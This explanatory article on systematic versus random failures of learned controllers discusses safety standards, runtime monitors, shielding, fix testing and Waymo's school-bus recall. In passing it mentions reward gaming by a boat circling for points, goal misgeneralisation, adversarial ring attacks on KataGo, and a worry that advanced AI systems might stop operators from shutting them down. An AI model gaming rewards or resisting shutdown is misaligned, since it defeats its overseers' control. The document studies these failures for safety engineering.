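Safety engineers already draw a distinction similar to the one between the two fleets. According to IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, a *random hardware failure* occurs at a random time because a component has degraded. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) defines the other kind as a failure with a deterministic link to a cause that people can remove only by changing something such as the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures. Lundteigen and Rausand add that a systematic fault causes a failure whenever its triggering condition is present. The trigger fleet therefore has a systematic fault, while the random fleet behaves more like ageing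 components.

The terms "random failure" and "systematic failure" can confuse anyone who takes "random" to mean "unpredictable". According to a note in IEC 61508, quoted in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic ones. Nobody knows when a particular relay will fail, but tests on thousands of relays give a dependable average failure rate. Anyone who knows what triggers a systematic fault can predict each failure when the trigger appears, but the long-run rate is harder to predict because it depends on how often the trigger will occur. A claim that a controller's failures are predictable should therefore specify whether it refers to individual failures or to their rate.

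Aviation has traditionally set numerical limits on the failure probability of hardware. Software has no such limits, according to Pai, and its developers must instead follow a more rigorous process when a failure would have worse consequences. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that hardware methods are also unsuitable for learned models, because counting random failures does not uncover the design problems that cause systematic ones. Pai nevertheless assigns a failure probability to a learned model, reasoning that its inputs occur with certain frequencies.

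These positions can be reconciled. A failure probability can correctly summarise how often the trigger fleet fails even though it contains no information about the fog. Its accuracy is also limited by the assessor's knowledge of P(x), and Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can fully characterise the inputs of a system as complex as a self-driving car. An assessor can use the probability to compare a controller with a target, but should report the conditions it depends on and continue to look for triggers.

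Some learned controllers fit neither category well. A policy that chooses actions partly at random may occasionally choose a disastrous one. Its failures occur at random times, yet no component has degraded, and only a change to the policy can prevent them. The chaotic walking controllers' falls in a noiseless simulator are systematic by definition, but if a tiny difference in starting position decides whether a controller falls, nobody could write a usable description of what triggers the falls.

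Lundteigen and Rausand say that if a trigger occurs at random, engineers can argue that the resulting failures are random too. Treating the failures as random is reasonable when calculating an average failure rate for one machine, but for a fleet or a backup system it would hide the risk of simultaneous failures.

Systematic faults are also harder to correct in a learned controller. In theory, a properly corrected fault never causes a failure again. An engineer can often correct conventional software by changing a few lines, but retraining changes the whole policy, and nobody can identify the part that contained the fault. KataGo still lost to new versions of the attack after its developers trained it on ring positions.

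### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance is inadequate, even though nothing in the car has broken. For example, a camera system may work as built but miss pedestrians in unusual clothing. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them.

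| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how developers make progress under this scheme. Identifying a hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it moves it to area 1. Under the same scheme, the ring positions in Go were in area 3 until researchers found them, and then moved to area 2. Later defences moved some variants to area 1, but new attacks showed that others had remained in area 3.

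Developers have to evaluate known hazardous scenarios explicitly. For unknown ones, they need statistical tests to show that the remaining risk is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. Bounds such as 3 ÷ n are useful here, subject to their assumptions. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are.

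Finding and removing many hazards may make a controller only slightly safer. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Suppose a search finds 50 triggers, each of which occurs on one trip in 100 million. Removing all of them would lower the trigger fleet's failure rate by at most one in two million trips, or 0.5%. Removing the fog failure alone would lower it far more. The assessor should therefore estimate how often each trigger occurs before counting its removal as progress, unless an opponent could produce the trigger on purpose.

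The four areas suit the trigger fleet much better than the random one, because the standard classifies scenarios and the random fleet's failures are not tied to any scenario. For that fleet, every scenario is slightly hazardous, and investigators would find nothing special about the one in which a failure happened to occur.

Under the standard, a misspecified reward resembles an inadequate specification. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to place. The reward was correct and the controller remains competent, so neither "inadequate specification" nor "inadequate performance" describes the problem very well. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also point out that planning, unlike perception, has no ground truth. An engineer can check whether a camera system detected a pedestrian, but has to compare a planned manoeuvre with a desired policy that people must first define.

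ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of a system, although it includes foreseeable misuse. An assessor who relied on it alone might leave out some of the opponents that a directed search would consider. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), two other standards, ISO/PAS 8800 and ANSI/UL 4600, address neural networks explicitly, and the latter covers adversarial weaknesses, but even together the existing standards don't cover all the limitations of such networks.

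### Which kind of failure is worse?

The main argument for preferring predictable failures is that people can guard against them. They can move the wall, keep the vehicles indoors during fog or fence off the area where a robot always overruns. The argument assumes that someone discovers the pattern before the failure does serious harm, that people or machines can recognise the triggering condition in time and that the guard leaves the controller useful. The last assumption fails for the boat that circled for points, because a guard could easily stop it from hitting other boats but would not make it finish a race.

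Langosco and colleagues suggest that competent pursuit of a wrong goal might be more dangerous than lost competence, because a capable controller can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states" while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. This argument is stronger when the bad states are harder to reach. Suppose a disaster requires 20 particular choices in a row, with four options each time. A controller that chooses at random has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of making them all, but a competent controller whose goal requires the disaster will cause it on nearly every run. Competence makes much less difference if a single wrong movement is enough, as when a robot arm swings beside someone's head.

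The argument also assumes that pursuing the wrong goal leads to harm. The CoinRun agent competently ran to the end of the level, and the only loss was a coin. Langosco and colleagues mainly worry about far more advanced systems, which might prevent their operators from shutting them down. If that happened, the operators' guard would not work even if the failure were entirely predictable.

Like the fog failure, a wrong goal can repeat across every copy of a controller if the copies share the same policy and meet similar conditions. The advantage is that one diagnosis then applies to all of them. A developer who finds the problem in one vehicle can warn the operators of the other 999 the same day, whereas one failure in the random fleet doesn't help predict which vehicle will fail next.

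Unpredictable failures are less directed, and if they are independent, they seldom happen all at once. Hägele and colleagues compare them to industrial accidents and expect that future AI systems may cause such accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This claim is about how often each kind of failure will occur, so the accidents could still be large. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, an industrial accident, killed thousands of people. The researchers also observe that sampling another answer from a language model often fixes an inconsistent failure. That helps only if someone notices the error before it has irreversible effects, such as damage from a robot driving into a wall.

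The strongest reason to fear unpredictable failures is that operators cannot guard against them specifically. Operators can limit a machine's speed, force or range, but these limits apply on every trip, including the 9,999 in 10,000 on which nothing would have gone wrong. The limits can greatly reduce the machine's performance, and how well they protect depends on how accurately operators have estimated the worst it can do.

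A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on:

expected harm = failure rate × share of failures that the guards miss × harm per unguarded failure

Suppose predictable and unpredictable failures are equally common, and the guards stop 99% of the predictable ones and none of the others. Predictable failures are then worse overall only if each one that gets through does more than 100 times as much harm as an unpredictable one. In a fenced cell, a robot arm's reach and strength limit the harm from any failure, so a ratio of 100 is implausible and the predictable failure is usually preferable. For a controller that can affect much more of the world, it may be impossible to put a limit on the harm, and the argument about wrong goals becomes much stronger.

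The 99% applies only after someone has found the pattern. Before that, the guards stop neither kind of failure, and the predictable kind has the added risk of occurring in every copy on the same day.

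## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

Developers can choose a remedy once an assessor knows how the controller fails. No standard prescribes the pairings in this table. A controller with several faults may need several remedies.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | What the developers must know first |
|---|---|---|
| The reward pays for an unwanted strategy | Correct the reward and retrain | What the reward left out |
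| Wrong goal after a distribution shift | Widen the training conditions so that the intended goal and its substitute come apart | Which features always went together in training |
| Lost competence after a distribution shift | Widen the training conditions to cover the new ones | Which conditions the controller will meet in use |
| Scatter from randomness | Make the policy less random, or average several attempts | Where the randomness enters, and whether the task allows repeats |
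| Scatter from sensitivity | Train for steadier motion | How fast nearby paths separate |
| Failure under a known trigger | Restrict where the controller operates, or block the harmful action | How to recognise the trigger in time |
| Failures that nobody can explain | Add a monitor with a simpler backup controller | Which states are dangerous, and what the backup can do |

A remedy based on a wrong diagnosis can leave the fault in place or strengthen it. Making the circling boat less random would only make its loop more regular. Correcting the reward doesn't help if the reward was already right. More training on the original CoinRun levels would make the agent better at running to the right-hand end, but placing the coin at random in 2% of levels made goal failures much rarer.

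The remedies also differ in speed. Retraining and retesting a controller can take weeks, but an operator can restrict it the same day, so it often makes sense to do both. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in Waymo's robotaxis, which might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping. Waymo took two steps to address the fault, and every affected car had an interim remedy by the time the company filed the report in May 2026.

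### Averaging several attempts

Suppose that E independent attempts at the same task have outcomes x₁ to x_E, each with average m and variance s². The average of the attempts is

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_E) ÷ E

Its expected value is still m, so if the intended outcome is t, the bias m − t doesn't change. The variances of independent quantities add up to E × s², and dividing a quantity by E divides its variance by E². Therefore

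variance of x̄ = E × s² ÷ E² = s² ÷ E

Controller B's stops scatter around the line with a variance of 4. If someone could average 16 of them, the variance would fall to 0.25 and the typical miss would shrink from 2 metres to half a metre. Averaging would barely reduce Controller A's error, because it always stops about 2 metres too far. Its mean squared error would fall from 4.01 to 4.0006.

Hägele and colleagues tested this with the language model o4-mini on GPQA's science questions. They collected 320 answers to each question and, within groups of up to 32 answers, averaged the probabilities the model gave to each option. They then compared ten groups of the same size that shared no answers. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, and the bias stayed the same, as the formula predicts. With groups of 32, about 3% of the original variance should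 remain.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If every pair of attempts has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ E]. With ρ = 0.2, averaging 16 attempts leaves a quarter of the variance instead of a sixteenth, and no number of attempts can reduce it below a fifth. Sixteen readings of the same blurred camera image are likely to be correlated in this way.

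Averaging rarely suits physical actions because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, it is usually impossible to reset the state of the world between attempts. Controller B can't make 16 stops and average them, because it can't go back and try again if the first one hits the wall.

A controller can average only what it calculates before it moves, such as its sensor readings or its estimate of where the line is. Averaging planned actions can be dangerous. If half the plans go left around a pillar and half go right, the average goes straight into it. A majority vote avoids this but helps only when each attempt is usually right. If three independent attempts are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

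Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction to reduce scatter too. For a moving machine, the natural form is feedback, in which the controller measures each deviation and steers to counter it.

### A monitor with a backup controller

A *runtime monitor* watches the controller while it works and hands over to a simpler, better understood controller before it is too late to avoid harm. At each check:

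1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates the worst state that this action could lead to before the next check.
3. The monitor works out whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety from that state.
4. If it could, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise the backup takes over.
5. The learned controller regains control only once the machine is well away from danger, so that the two don't keep swapping.

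Suppose a robot approaches a wall at its top speed v of 2 metres per second, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds (T), and the backup simply brakes at a rate a of 2 metres per second squared. The backup needs

v × T + v² ÷ 2a = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres

If the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the backup has to take control 1.3 metres from the wall. If a wet floor halves the braking, that distance rises to 2.3 metres. If the designers allowed only for dry floors, a robot on a wet one could hit the wall at about 1.4 metres per second.

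The monitor protects equally well against a learned overrun and random scatter, so it is useful when it's unclear why the robot is heading for the wall. But its designers have to know which states are dangerous, how quickly the machine can reach them, how wrong the sensors can be and how well the backup works in the worst permitted conditions. Braking is an easy backup for a wheeled robot, but a two-legged robot can't simply stop in mid-stride, and a car that stops on a railway crossing may be in more danger than before.

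The monitor also needs information that doesn't depend on the controller's own estimates, because these can be misleading, as KataGo's estimate of its winning chances was during the ring attack.

When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose a controller fails on one trip in 10,000, and the monitor catches 95% of these failures but intervenes needlessly on one trip in 1,000. The failure rate falls to one trip in 200,000, but more than nine in ten interventions are false alarms. Operators who see mostly false alarms may be tempted to switch the monitor off.

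### Shielding

A *shield* leaves the learned controller in charge but removes any action that could break a formal rule, such as "never enter the stairwell". It needs a model of the world that lists every state, every action and every state to which each action might lead. From this model, a program calculates in advance the states in which the controller can always keep the rule:

W₀ = all states that do not already break the rule

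Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ with at least one action that cannot lead outside Wₖ

The program repeats the second line until nothing changes. During operation, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the machine inside the final set.

A robot moves along a corridor of five cells with stairs in cell 5. It can wait, go back one cell or go forward one cell, but it sometimes slips when going forward and travels two. Cell 4 slopes so steeply that the robot may slide onto the stairs whatever it does. W₀ contains cells 1 to 4. The program removes cell 4 because no action there is safe. The robot can always wait in cells 1 to 3, so the program removes no more cells and the calculation stops.

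The shield therefore blocks the forward move from cell 2, although at worst this move takes the robot only to cell 4. A simpler check that looked one step ahead for stairs would have allowed it. The drawback is that the robot can go forward only from cell 1. A less strict shield might allow moves whose chance of ever leading to the stairs is below some limit, but the designers would then also need to know the probability of a slip.

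The guarantee covers only what is in the model. If a slip can carry the robot three cells, the forward move from cell 1 is no longer safe, but the shield will still allow it. The shield also depends on sensors that report the right cell. A developer who uses a shield during training should keep using it afterwards, because a controller that could never approach the stairs may not have learned to avoid them.

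### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo has had to correct one dangerous behaviour in public. In every US state, traffic in both directions on a two-lane road without a median must stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended from the side.

On 17 October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Waymo's cars. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident that prompted it, in Atlanta on 22 September. A driverless car approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA knew of only this incident, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so investigators thought there had very likely been others.

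Waymo gave two different explanations. It told the press that the car in the Atlanta incident had approached from an angle at which the lights and the stop sign could not be seen (Insurance Journal, 2025). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December, instead attributes the cars' behaviour to a software release that came into wide use in mid-September and changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars have features that stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

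According to the second explanation, the behaviour had a trigger, and the cars' priorities were in the wrong order. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and changed the software so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. They installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles and required no further work, because all of them already had the new software.

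### Violations before and after the fix

Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded most of the known violations. Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025) gives the dates of the first 19 clips, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 by mid-January. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports 23 and also gives the count for Atlanta.

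| Who counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Austin schools | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 violations |
| Austin schools | August 2025 to January 2026 | 23 or 24 violations |
| Atlanta schools | May 2025 to late January 2026 | 9 violations |
| Waymo | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 citations linked to the recalled behaviour |

Five of Austin's first 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that its updates were in place. The district's lawyer took this as proof that the updates didn't work. But the cars were still receiving them until 17 November, and the last of the clips is from 14 November, so the five cars may still have had the old software. Waymo could check whether they did. If half of all encounters then involved updated cars and the fix had no effect, the chance that all five violations involved cars without it would be only 1 in 32.

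Violations after 17 November are better evidence. The district reported one on 1 December, according to a Reuters article in the AI Incident Database, and Blad describes another on 19 December. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

Even so, Austin's early figures can't show whether the fix helped. The first 19 violations occurred over about twelve school weeks, and the next five over about five weeks, allowing for holidays. If the violation rate had stayed the same, we would expect about seven of the 24 in the later period, and the probability of five or fewer would be more than 20%. The number of Waymo cars on the road may also have changed.

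### The remote assistant's answer

The best-documented violation happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, one of them behind the Waymo, and there was no crash.

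In this case the car stopped and asked the right question, so the immediate problem was that the assistant, a kind of backup, gave the wrong answer. A shield with the rule "never pass a school bus whose stop arm is out" would probably have prevented the behaviour that Waymo described in the recall, because the car would have had to stay still even if its software estimated that it was in the way. The shield would not have helped on 12 January if it had accepted the assistant's answer, or in Atlanta if the car couldn't detect the signals.

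A second assistant's opinion might have helped on 12 January. A stopped car can wait, so this is one of the few driving decisions for which averaging several answers is practical. Averaging would work only if the assistants' mistakes were independent. If the picture on the screen didn't show the flashing lights clearly, a second assistant might well have given the same answer.

### Waymo's replies and the recall query

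Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This restriction would have worked whatever the cause, but Waymo would have lost over eight hours of service a day. Waymo declined, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

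In January, Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the Austin violations had led to a collision, and that he was confident the cars did better around school buses than human drivers. (A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica that month, causing minor injuries, but apparently no school bus was involved.) The absence of collisions is encouraging but limited evidence, because by the rule of three, 33 violations without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 9% per violation.

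The comparison with human drivers is plausible but unproven. Austin's cameras record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's cars account for a tiny share of these, but Austin also has far fewer Waymo cars than human drivers. A fair comparison would need to account for how many stopped buses each group met.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, reports that NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents" and found that most happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It isn't a finding that the fix failed, but it can lead to a new or wider recall. The Straits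 Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

The fix may have lowered the rate of incidents even if most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November 2025, and roughly 37 school weeks passed between that date and the query. If NHTSA counted incidents equally thoroughly in both periods, most would fall after the fix even if it had cut the weekly rate by two thirds.

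Waymo's reply makes such a large effect less likely. If the incidents, and not just the citations, ended in March, those after the November fix all happened within about 15 school weeks. If they were a majority of the total, the fix would have cut the weekly rate by less than 40%, and some later change would account for more of the improvement. NHTSA hasn't published the dates, so both calculations are only illustrations.

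### One trigger, several causes or scattered errors?

To choose the next remedy, Waymo and NHTSA need to know what the remaining violations have in common. The right data could show which of three possible patterns the violations fit.

| Pattern | Violations compared with other encounters | Replaying one violation many times | Result of fixing one condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One remaining trigger | They share a condition that is rare elsewhere | It nearly always recurs, and stops when the condition is removed | Nearly all violations stop |
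| Several causes | They form groups, each with its own condition | It recurs, but for different reasons in different groups | One group disappears |
| Scattered errors | They look like the others | It recurs only sometimes | Little changes |

The comparison requires records of the encounters that went well. If 30 of 40 violations happened on four-lane roads, that is evidence that the lanes are the trigger only if fewer than three quarters of all encounters happen on such roads. For every encounter, the log should contain the software version, the positions of the car and the bus, whether the signals were visible, whether the car judged that it was blocking the bus, and any question sent to a remote assistant, along with the answer.

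The public evidence suggests several causes. Waymo blamed a hidden stop sign in one case and a mistaken judgement about blocking the bus in others, and on 12 January a person gave a wrong answer. Austin's transport director said that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some don't stop at all. Stopping and then driving on fits the recall report, but a car that never stops may have a different fault.

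The public reports do not establish whether reinforcement learning was involved, or which component failed in most of the incidents. The release that exposed the problem changed a method for predicting other road users, but Waymo's recall report doesn't explain how that method works or how the company trained it. The case is therefore evidence about how to check a fix, not about the faults of controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

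### Testing a fix

The number of tests depends heavily on the diagnosis. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that violations happen in fewer than one encounter in 10,000 takes 30,000 ordinary encounters without a violation. A fleet that has 3,000 encounters a week would need ten weeks. A single car on a test track, meeting a bus every two minutes, would need 1,000 hours.

If there is only one trigger, and it occurs in one encounter in 1,000, the developers can stage it instead. They then only have to show that the car fails in fewer than 10% of encounters with the trigger, since a tenth of one in 1,000 is one in 10,000. That takes 29 staged encounters without a violation, because a car that failed 10% of the time would have just under a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of passing them all. This is far fewer encounters than unstaged testing would need, but the 29 tests don't check for any other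 cause. That is one possible explanation of how a four-hour session with seven buses could seem reasonable and still be followed by more violations.

A test that allows no violations will also reject many good fixes. The next table gives the number of ordinary encounters needed for the same limit of one in 10,000, and the chance that a repaired controller would pass.

| Violations allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
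|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,200 | 57% | Over 99% |

A controller that is only twice as good as the target will probably fail all but the longest of these tests. Before the test starts, the developers therefore have to choose its length and the number of violations allowed. If they extend a test whenever a violation would make it fail, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

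A reasonable procedure for testing a fix would be:

1. Define the failure and the encounter in writing. For the buses, an encounter might begin when a car comes within 50 metres of a school bus with flashing lights, and any movement past the bus before the arm folds back would be a failure.
2. Keep any restriction in force until the test is over.
3. Replay every recorded failure with the new software, many times and with small changes in position, speed and light. A failure that survives shows at once that the fix is incomplete.
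4. Search for new variants, like those that beat KataGo's defences, and retune the search for the new controller. For the buses, the search should cover hidden stop signs, unfamiliar patterns of lights and wrong answers from remote assistants.
5. Check what the fix might have broken. Waymo's cars had a good reason to avoid blocking priority vehicles, so a car that now waits too readily for school buses could obstruct an ambulance.
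6. Freeze the software and run the planned number of ordinary encounters, with someone other than the developers deciding what counts as a failure.
7. Install the fix in a randomly chosen half of the fleet first, and compare the two halves in the same cities during the same weeks. This removes the effects of holidays, weather and a growing fleet, which make Austin's before-and-after figures so hard to read.
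8. Continue to count encounters and failures after the release, and decide in advance how many failures will bring the restriction back.

The count in the last step should come from a source that would capture the failures. Waymo's record of no citations since March depends on buses having cameras and police issuing tickets. Suppose its cars met 3,000 stopped school buses a week for 20 school weeks after March. The absence of citations would imply a violation rate below about one in 20,000 if cameras covered all 60,000 encounters, but only below about one in 2,000 if they covered a tenth of them. Both figures also assume that Waymo didn't change the relevant software during those weeks.
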